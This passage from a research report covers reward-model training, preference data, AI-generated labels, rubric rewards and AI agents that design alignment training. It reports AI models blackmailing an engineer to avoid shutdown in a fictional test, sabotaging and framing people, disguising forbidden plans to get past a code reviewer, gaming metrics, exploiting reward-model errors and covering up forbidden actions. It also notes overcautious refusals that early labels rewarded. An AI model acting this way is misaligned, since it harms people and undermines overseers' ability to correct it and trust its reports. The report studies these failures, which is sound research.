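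The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because wrong labels in the test data probably limit even a perfect reward model to a score of about 75%. A reward model with 100 billion parameters would reach that limit with about 590,000 comparisons, roughly seven times as many as the formula's reference point of 80,000.

The fit also applies only to helpfulness. When Bai and colleagues trained on the summary comparisons, results changed abruptly between reward models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and they found no simple formula for the results. They also found that accuracy fell when both answers in a pair had high scores. As assistants improve, more pairs will have two high-scoring answers, so a dataset large enough for a weak assistant may be too small for a better one.

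### How reward-model benchmarks work

Accuracy on unseen comparisons from the same dataset measures how well a reward model predicts the same raters' choices on similar prompts. To test broader ability, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts, each with two or more answers, one of them marked as the best. The usual measure is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher, so random guessing gets 50%. Some benchmarks are harder because the reward model has to pick the best of several answers.

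Benchmarks differ in how their makers decided which answer was better. RewardBench, the first and best known, has 2,985 items on chat, safety and reasoning, which its makers built semi-automatically and checked by hand. One part of PPE contains 16,000 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models. The other part contains answers to mathematics, programming and knowledge questions with known solutions. In RMB, GPT-4 supplied most of the ratings and people checked them. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher when the worse one has more attractive formatting.

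### Large datasets from the wrong source

Shen and colleagues compared four public datasets with between 30,000 and 200,000 comparisons each. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of different sizes. Larger samples improved accuracy on test data from the same source, but the gains differed greatly between datasets. Each doubling of SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of answers, added between 2.4% and 4.7% on average, depending on the model. With Anthropic's data, the models reached 95% of their final accuracy using only 10% to 25% of the comparisons.

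On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one case, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. Much of that difference probably reflects how relevant the data was to the test, rather than its quality. SafeRLHF gave the best results on safety at every sample size, while Anthropic's data gave the best results on reasoning and a third dataset, UltraFeedback, on chat.

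A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets and another on all of them together. The model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4% across seven benchmarks, and the model trained on the combination averaged 68.9%. A set of 100,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena gave the best score of any dataset on the Chatbot Arena part of PPE, but only 61.7% on average across the seven benchmarks.

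Training on Anthropic's harmlessness data gave the worst results, with an average of 44.8% and a score of 42% on the Chatbot Arena choices, which is worse than guessing. Bai and colleagues saw this effect in 2022, when reward models trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness, and vice versa. A refusal is often the more harmless answer but the less helpful one. A reward model that has learned only one of these standards will therefore get many comparisons about the other backwards, and more labels of the same kind would make that worse.

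#### Random errors

Random labelling errors did less damage than an unsuitable source. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in each dataset, and the reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. This is because random reversals weaken a preference without changing its direction. If 90% of raters prefer answer A, reversing 30% of the labels leaves A with 66% of the wins, so a reward model with enough data still learns to score A higher. Its predictions become less confident, and the predicted probabilities in the experiment moved towards 50%.

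These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing is right half the time. A reward model that falls from 75% to 70% keeps 93% of its accuracy but loses a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Real errors can also lean in one direction, unlike random reversals.

#### More prompts or more answers

A dataset can grow by adding prompts or by adding answers to the same prompts. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using 11,000 mathematics questions. One series kept all the questions and increased the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. The two series make it possible to compare datasets of the same size, such as 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each, which both contain 55,000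 solutions.

For the same number of solutions, training on more questions produced a better reward model. The gap was wider when the model chose among 64 new solutions instead of 4. This tests variety more cleanly than Aouad and colleagues' experiment on the square-root-of-log law, which always increased the numbers of prompts and labels together. However, the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not which one a person preferred, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

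### Fifteen million votes from online forums

People also express preferences without being hired to. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes on question-and-answer forums. For each question, they sampled two answers and treated the one with more net votes as the winner. They first trained a reward model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. StackExchange, where many questions are technical, gave better results than Reddit or Quora on every benchmark. Pairs from its mathematics board alone did almost as well as pairs from the whole site.

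The team then trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange. The effect of more data depended on what the test measured.

| Type of test | What the reward model must do | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spot an inserted error or a fluent answer that misses the question | Improvement at all three sizes |
| Objective | Pick the answer that is correct by a known solution or test | Improvement on all tests at 72 billion parameters, on a few at 7 billion, on none at 1.5 billion |
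| Subjective | Predict the choices of Chatbot Arena users, trained raters or GPT-4 | Little or none at any size, and sometimes a decline |

Style partly explains the subjective results. Early in training, the reward model relied heavily on length. It was right 82% of the time when the forum preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when the forum preferred the shorter one. As training went on, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose steadily. The model got better at predicting forum votes by relying less on length. But Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 often reward long, heavily formatted answers, so relying less on length could lower the model's score on the subjective tests.

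Wang and colleagues checked this by adjusting the scores for length and formatting. The largest model then did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but more training data still did not help. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the people or models that labeled the tests disagree about more than length and formatting. Errors in the test labels are a less likely explanation for the plateau, at least on Chatbot Arena, because Liu and colleagues later predicted 77% of users' choices there with a much smaller model. Wang and colleagues' models predicted at most 69%, even after further training on other preference data.

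The point at which more data stops helping can depend on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 256 answers, and an AI judge then graded the chosen answers. The 72-billion-parameter model did best on AlpacaEval after 600,000 training pairs, but on Arena-Hard it kept improving until about 10 million. Only the Arena-Hard judge has instructions to value concise answers, which fits with the reward model giving less weight to length as it trained on more data.

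Training on the forum votes first also improved the results of later training on ordinary preference data. Wang and colleagues took the 72-billion-parameter model, with and without the forum training, and trained it further on three other datasets. With the smallest dataset, about 7,000 comparisons, the forum training raised accuracy on mathematics from 69.9% to 77.2% and on Chatbot Arena choices from 64.8% to 66.7%. With the largest, about 800,000 comparisons, it added 3.7 points on mathematics and 0.8 on Chatbot Arena choices. Free votes can therefore replace some of the more expensive labels, but they help less when a developer already has many of those labels.

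### How Skywork-Reward-V2 combines human and AI labels

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI gathered 40 million existing pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources, rather than collecting new ones, and tried to work out which labels to trust. In over 99% of the pairs, models had written at least part of the text. People checked a small sample of the labels, and the team used that sample to guide AI models in checking the rest.

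The first step was to build a gold set. Language models wrote a short description of each pair, which covered the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good answer would need, and how to judge this case. A human rater then used the description to compare the two answers. Raters had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

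The team had fewer than 20 raters, including some of the researchers. Labeling a pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. The raters produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That would come to roughly 100,000 labels, but the team says only that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs.

In the second step, the team looked for the reward model's weaknesses by training it on AI-labelled pairs and testing it on the gold set. For each gold pair, p was the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice. If p was 0.5 or less, the reward model had failed, and the team retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up. A correct prediction therefore led to four new pairs if p was 0.6, but only one if p was 0.95.

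In the third step, AI judges labelled these new pairs. Each judge saw up to eight similar pairs from the gold set, with their human labels, as examples. Several models judged each pair more than once, with the two answers in random order. The team combined the verdicts, retrained the reward model and started again. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs.

The last step extended this process to tens of millions of pairs without further human work. A pair kept its existing label if that label matched the preference of the best reward model so far. Otherwise, AI judges chose the label, again guided by human examples. In a stricter check, the label also had to match the preference of a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. After this filtering, 26 million pairs remained. For an experimental version, the team also trained on the rejected pairs with their labels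 reversed.

To test the filter, people judged a sample of its decisions. They agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. When the team ran the same test with two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. The human-checked labels therefore made the filter much better, although people would still reject about one in seven of the labels it keeps.

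The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% across the seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%.

### Which parts of the process mattered

Liu and colleagues tested the process on an earlier version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced no improvement over the seed model, which they had trained on the small starting dataset. The table shows the average benchmark score as data accumulated over the eight rounds of the human-guided stage.

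| Treatment of the pairs | Starting data | After round 4 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by AI judges and a reward model, without human labels | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtering guided by human labels | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided filtering, with rejected pairs reversed and added | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

More detailed tests on the first round show a similar pattern. Filtering by AI judges alone added 0.1 points to the seed model's score, which could be due to chance. Human curation added 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with plain AI labelling.

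A separate comparison makes it less clear that human judgement is better. The same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What the raters had | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| The AI-written descriptions and guidelines as well | 1.1 points |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 3.2 points |

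Before the experiment, the team had confirmed that reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of one another. The 0.4-point gain from unaided raters is smaller than that, so it may reflect a difference between the sets. The 3.2-point gain is much less likely to, but it came from raters who used AI tools and AI-written guidelines, whereas most early preference datasets came from people without such help.

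The evidence against purely AI-based curation is also less general than it looks. In the early stages, the judges included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale. In the run without human labels, the AI judges saw only the pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the existing label, so any error the two shared went uncorrected.

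Another of the team's results suggests that better AI labelling was possible. The combined verdicts of all the judges used during the project averaged 86.0% on the seven benchmarks, slightly more than the finished 8-billion-parameter reward model. They also scored higher than the experimental version on the two benchmarks with checkable answers. A run in which the strongest judges labelled every pair might therefore have come closer to the human-guided result.

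#### What curation leaves out

The process makes labels more reliable partly by avoiding difficult pairs. Raters prioritised pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded those they could not decide on. About three quarters of the pairs are objective by the team's estimate, and over 95% are in English. The filter also favours labels that a reward model trained on fewer than 20 people's judgements would predict, so it can remove unusual preferences along with mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences and that some discarded pairs may have been correct.

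### Better scores and better assistants

A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a reward model will train a good assistant. Benchmarks use existing answers, so they do not test for over-optimisation on the new answers that a policy learns to write. They also usually count only which answer gets the higher score. If a reward model gives one absurd answer an enormous score, its accuracy hardly changes, but the policy may learn to give that answer all the time.

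Liu and colleagues tested 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently rise. Of the 20 models with the best RewardBench scores, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data. One model scored 94.3% on RewardBench but only 42.1% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the better style and random guessing would score 50%.

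The team also trained assistants with four reward models. The last column gives the average score of an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B across four benchmarks of answer quality. The assistant scored 33.2 before this training.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven reward-model benchmarks | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 |
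| Older Skywork, 27 billion | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 |

The first reward model scored 93% on RewardBench, yet training with it made the assistant worse. The second had a higher RewardBench score than the third but produced a weaker assistant. The average of all seven benchmarks ranked the four reward models in the same order as the quality of the assistants they produced, and it did so again when the assistant was built on another model, Qwen2.5 7B. Testing reward models in several ways therefore seems much safer than relying on one benchmark. But the comparison covered only four reward models, and AI judges rather than people graded most of the assistants' answers.

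A reward model's scores can overstate how much an assistant has improved in people's judgment. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare successive versions of an assistant during training, and their comparisons showed much less improvement than the reward model's scores implied. One reason was that the reward model had scored single replies in existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the assistants. In another experiment, the researchers split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only the first model to train an assistant. The two models gave similar scores until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores, a sign that the assistant was exploiting errors specific to that model.

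#### More prompts for the assistant

Developers can also add prompts to the reinforcement learning that follows, which needs no new comparisons but relies more heavily on the reward model. Hou and colleagues trained assistants on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout training, while results in mathematics and programming improved quickly and then levelled off. A reward model with 32 billion parameters gave better results on reasoning than one with 9 billion, but worse results on a test of general preferences. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model learned more of the noise in the preference labels.

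In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance also saw no improvement when they simply added 5 million new prompts to an existing million. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. For about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the assistant's answer above a reference answer that was supposed to be correct or the best of several attempts. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer.

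To address this, they kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where the assistant had more to learn and the reward was harder to exploit. They also started training with programming and mathematics, where results can be checked with tests and known answers. Together, the two changes raised the score on one of the company's own test sets by 1.1 points over training on the original million prompts. This figure combines the effects of prompt selection and order, so it can't be used to tell how much of the gain came from better selection.

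### Volume with and without quality control

Without quality control, more comparisons mainly help a reward model predict the preferences of similar raters on similar prompts. Suppose a developer has 80,000 comparisons and pays 50 cents for each new one. Under the 2022 fit, doubling the dataset would cost $40,000 and add about one percentage point of accuracy. Doubling it again, for about one more point, would cost $80,000. Pairs from other sources may add nothing, as with Skywork's 12 million uncurated pairs.

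The forum votes seem to be an exception, since error detection kept improving as the data grew to 15 million votes. But a vote total already combines the judgements of many readers, which removes some of the noise before researchers collect the data. StackExchange also did better than the other two forums, so choosing the source was another way to control data quality.

Careful curation makes additional preference data considerably more useful. Skywork's reward model averaged 79.0% on six benchmarks with about a million human-guided pairs, and the final version averaged about 86% with 26 million pairs. These figures come from different versions of the dataset, but they suggest a gain of roughly 1.5 points per doubling, at sizes well beyond the point where uncurated data had stopped helping. Liu and colleagues put the human-checked share at only a couple of percent of the final training pairs,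 so most of the growth did not require more human work.

That result applies best to questions with a right answer, which make up most of Skywork's data. Where people want different things, a larger dataset filtered the same way would mostly repeat the first raters' preferences. To represent other groups, a developer would need gold labels from those groups before adding more pairs.

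## Experiments that replace human labels with AI feedback

In Skywork's project, AI judges worked from examples that people had labelled. Other experiments have removed human labels from part of the training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was the first to do this with a language model. It used AI labels to make an assistant harmless and human labels to make it helpful.

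### Critique, revision and comparison

Anthropic's team started with a model that they had trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it usually complied with harmful requests. They gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The team then instructed the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The team then had it rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against hacking. The model critiqued and revised its answer to each prompt four times, following instructions drawn at random from 16 written principles. Finally, the team trained a fresh model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

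Bai and colleagues found that the model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they revised an answer without a critique. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The second stage works like ordinary RLHF with a different labeller. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model was given the conversation, one of the 16 principles and the two answers, marked A and B, and chose between them. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The label was the probability that this model gave each answer. If it gave A 70%, the reward model was trained to predict 70%, which worked much better than recording A as the winner. When the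 labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. Training on these made the assistant's answers more extreme, so the team limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

The final reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. They had also written the principles and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and had supplied the labels used to train the original helpful model.

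Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of finished assistants and chose the better reply at each turn. They judged the AI-labelled assistant to be more harmless, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained entirely on human labels. But the two kinds of label reflected different standards. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project, whose workers had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". Anthropic told the new crowdworkers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection, as the AI-labelled assistant was designed to do. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have produced an equally good assistant.

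The experiment is stronger evidence that AI labels make a standard easier to change. Anthropic could rewrite a few sentences and run the labelling again instead of collecting new human comparisons. The team did this on a small scale after finding that too much training made the assistant scold users or add stock phrases telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but people first had to notice the problem.

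### AI and human labels for the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, then used each to train a small assistant. The AI labels came from PaLM 2 Large, a language model that had been trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning, so they did not depend on an earlier round of RLHF.

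The labelling prompt began with instructions, sometimes followed by a few worked examples, and then gave the post, the two summaries and an unfinished line such as "Preferred Response=". The team recorded the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next word. Because the order of the summaries affected the model's choice, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the model gave a summary 80% when it came first and 60% when it came second, the label was 70%. They also tried having the model write out its reasoning before choosing.

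Human evaluators ranked the finished models' answers. The table shows how often they preferred the first model in each comparison.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Trained on human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Trained on AI labels against trained on human labels | 50% | 52% |

The differences between AI and human labels are not statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators marked each answer separately. They judged 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model.

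That last result may reflect flaws in the human labels more than the quality of the AI labels. The dialogue data came from Anthropic's early dataset, whose harmlessness labels were often doubtful. An assistant that refuses everything would also have a perfect harmlessness rate, so the rate cannot show which assistant was better overall.

Lee and colleagues also relied on some human judgement for the labelling. They tried several prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task and used the prompt whose labels agreed best with the human ones. This took far fewer human labels than a full training set would. They estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone, though they thought that other ways of combining them might work.

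In a further experiment, a small language model replaced the reward model and scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred the trained assistant to the starting model 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpful dialogue. In the dialogue task, the scoring model was identical to the starting model, so the assistant improved by training on its own judgements. A model can apparently recognise better answers than it usually writes. The experiment does not show how long this improvement could continue.

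### Larger datasets and newer labellers

UltraFeedback, released in 2023, applied AI labelling on a larger scale. GPT-4 scored answers from many models to about 64,000 prompts, rating each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers can turn such scores into comparisons by treating the higher-scoring answer as the winner, but a labeller comparing the answers directly may choose a different one. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover found that preferences inferred from scores disagreed with direct comparisons about 60% of the time, for both human and AI labellers. They also found that models trained on comparisons did better than models trained on scores when the evaluator compared answers, but not when the evaluator scored them.

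These labellers are now several generations old. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) still cites the early finding that human evaluators had no significant preference between RLAIF and RLHF. In the most similar recent experiment, Skywork's from 2025, filtering guided by human labels beat filtering by AI alone, although the judges included models from 2024. We can't infer much from either result about the best labellers of late 2026, which are much stronger on questions with a right answer. Greater ability may help less on questions of taste, because the labeller has to predict what particular people want.

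Human feedback is more biased than a common description suggests, since people have rewarded copied summaries and links that did not work. The same 2025 tutorial repeats that description, in which human feedback is high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback is low in noise and high in bias.

### When the final judge has the labeller's biases

A model's win rate can rise because the model has improved or because it has learned what impresses the judge. Suppose two assistants are equally good, except that one has learned from its labeller to put invented references in 40% of its answers. A judge who is impressed by references picks that assistant every time it includes them and half the time otherwise, so its win rate is 70%. If the judge instead looks the references up and rejects the answers that contain them, the win rate is 30%.

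Human evaluators avoid this problem only if they do not share the labeller's bias. Lee and colleagues' evaluators probably had much in common with the people who supplied the human labels, which would have favoured the model trained on those labels. The tie is therefore good evidence that AI labels can match human ones by human standards. But if PaLM 2, the raters and the evaluators all overlooked the same kind of error, the win rates would not reveal it. A preference for longer answers was one possible shared bias, because both trained models wrote longer answers than the starting model. Both still beat the starting model after the team adjusted for length, but the team could not make such an adjustment for a bias that nobody had thought to measure.

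### Turning a checklist into a reward

Rubric training extends reinforcement learning to fields such as medicine, where a program can't check most answers. An AI judge scores each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one set of about 20,000 prompts for medicine and another for science. Language models, usually given a reference answer, wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt. That is at least 140,000 criteria per field, far more than a team of doctors could write cheaply.

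The models also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In the simplest version,

reward = total weight of the criteria that the answer meets / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a user with a severe headache asks whether to take more than the recommended dose of a painkiller. An invented rubric, with two possible answers, might look like this.

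| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user not to exceed the maximum dose | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests rest and fluids | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids recommending a second product with the same ingredient | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.2/2.9 = 0.76 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

Answer A gets the higher reward, but B gets 0.66 despite failing the essential criterion. Gunjal and colleagues' model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm made those that scored above the group's average more probable. If the average were 0.5, training would reinforce B as well as A. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a slightly different formula, in which undesirable properties have negative weights and an answer earns credit for avoiding them. That formula would give the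 same two rewards here.

Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than fixed weights, perhaps because the judge could treat one dangerous error as decisive, but nobody can see exactly how the judge combined the criteria. A generic rubric used for every prompt, with criteria such as conciseness and correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

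#### Results in medicine and science

The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best rubric method achieved a relative gain of up to 31% over training on an AI judge's direct scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7%.

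A smaller experiment compared rubrics from different sources. It used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's direct score | 23.9% |
| AI judge's score after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

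Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' own when the model had a reference answer, but the score fell by 3.9 points without one. Gunjal and colleagues say that either experts or stronger language models wrote the reference answers. The result still suggests that an expert's time may be better spent writing a good answer than turning it into a checklist.

The HealthBench results have the weakness described above, because GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and the test. Physicians decided what a good answer should contain, but GPT-4o-mini checked whether each answer contained it. If it grades vague warnings as clear, the trained model can learn to give vague warnings and still score well. The GPQA gain is smaller but more trustworthy, since that test has known answers.

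Using several judges may reduce the problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method in which a group of AI judges supplies the reward during training, and how much their scores differ is part of the signal. Earlier work used such panels mainly to evaluate finished models. The method would still miss mistakes that all the judges share.

Rubrics can also help where automatic checks exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. It also reports that using known answers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than either signal alone.

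### Training on reasons

By 2026, Anthropic's constitution had grown to about 20,000 words, according to the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of training a model on the constitution's content.

Kutasov and colleagues were trying to fix a failure in the Claude 4 models. In a fictional scenario, the model works as an agent with access to a company's email, where it finds that an engineer is about to shut it down and sees evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools.

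Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas, then on conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the short pieces into which a model divides text.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
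| Similar dilemmas, with answers in which the model behaved well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also discussed ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

An AI judge selected the well-behaved answers in the second row. The team also tried selecting them with the reward model used for RLHF, and that worked even worse. They suspect that this reward model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such unfamiliar settings. If so, the problem was the coverage of its training data rather than the amount, since it had not learned to judge an agent's actions from a large stock of preferences about chats.

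Claude did most of the work of making the advice data, writing the users' questions, drafting answers and rewriting each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The rewriting was crucial, because without it misbehaviour was 19%. Training on the advice data and training on test-like dilemmas led to similar test scores, but the advice data gave the best results on a broader automated assessment, while the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour outside the test. A developer could not have seen this difference from the test scores alone.

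In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

#### How far the effects spread

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less success with a similar method. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of chats and agents, training on documents about aligned AI gave much the same results as training on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different documents, models and later training. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness,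 which is more likely to preserve good behaviour than training in reasoning.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not an experiment, but it came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, when Anthropic had used those methods on several released models. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The May results show that training on reasons can carry over to some unfamiliar situations, but not that it will carry over to most. Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

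### AI agents that design the training

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment that went beyond labelling, in which AI agents invented the training methods. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time and compared their scores on a shared leaderboard. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods trained the small model on its own outputs.

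The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced researchers, 28 in total, proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea in every case. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the best AI method closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the best human idea closed 20%.

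The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The improvements may also have weakened instruction-following. The agents' methods had to pass a check on general ability, but they could pass even if scores on its instruction-following test fell by up to about 11 to 13 points. Those scores fell for all ten failures, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points.

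#### Who defined and measured the failures

The agents were good at raising benchmark scores, but people made those scores meaningful by choosing the ten failures and the benchmarks for each. People read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from every candidate benchmark before accepting it. This work was essential because improvements did not carry over to other benchmarks when the agents optimised for only one.

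AI did much of the measuring. Some benchmarks graded answers by fixed rules, but others used a language model. In the open-ended audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played the user and judged the replies. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the agents' code for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of the 39 involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in a few, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The true number could be higher, since the reviewer was the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots.

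Human review can fail as well. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an analysis of another group's experiments, describes a researcher who knew the task well but did not notice that an AI worker had spent some of its time gaming the metric. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that researchers can already measure. A new kind of failure has no benchmark for the agents to optimise.

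In a final experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples, whereas Llama 2-Chat, an open assistant from 2023, used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. This fits the idea that a model which already understands good behaviour needs few examples to learn which behaviour its developers want. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agents had optimised for the same audit that produced the final score.

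### Which jobs people kept

The table divides the work in these experiments by who did it.

| Experiment | Work given to AI | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Labelling for harmlessness | Writing the principles, labelling for helpfulness, judging the finished assistants |
| AI labels for summaries and dialogue | Labelling | Writing the instructions, supplying labels to test the labeller, judging the finished assistants |
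| Rubrics in medicine and science | Writing most criteria, scoring answers in training and on HealthBench | Supplying some expert knowledge through reference answers and the physicians' test rubrics |
| Ethical advice, documents and stories | Writing, revising and selecting training examples | Writing the constitution, designing the tests |
| AI agents as researchers | Inventing methods, making training data, reviewing code, much of the scoring | Choosing the failures, selecting and checking the benchmarks |

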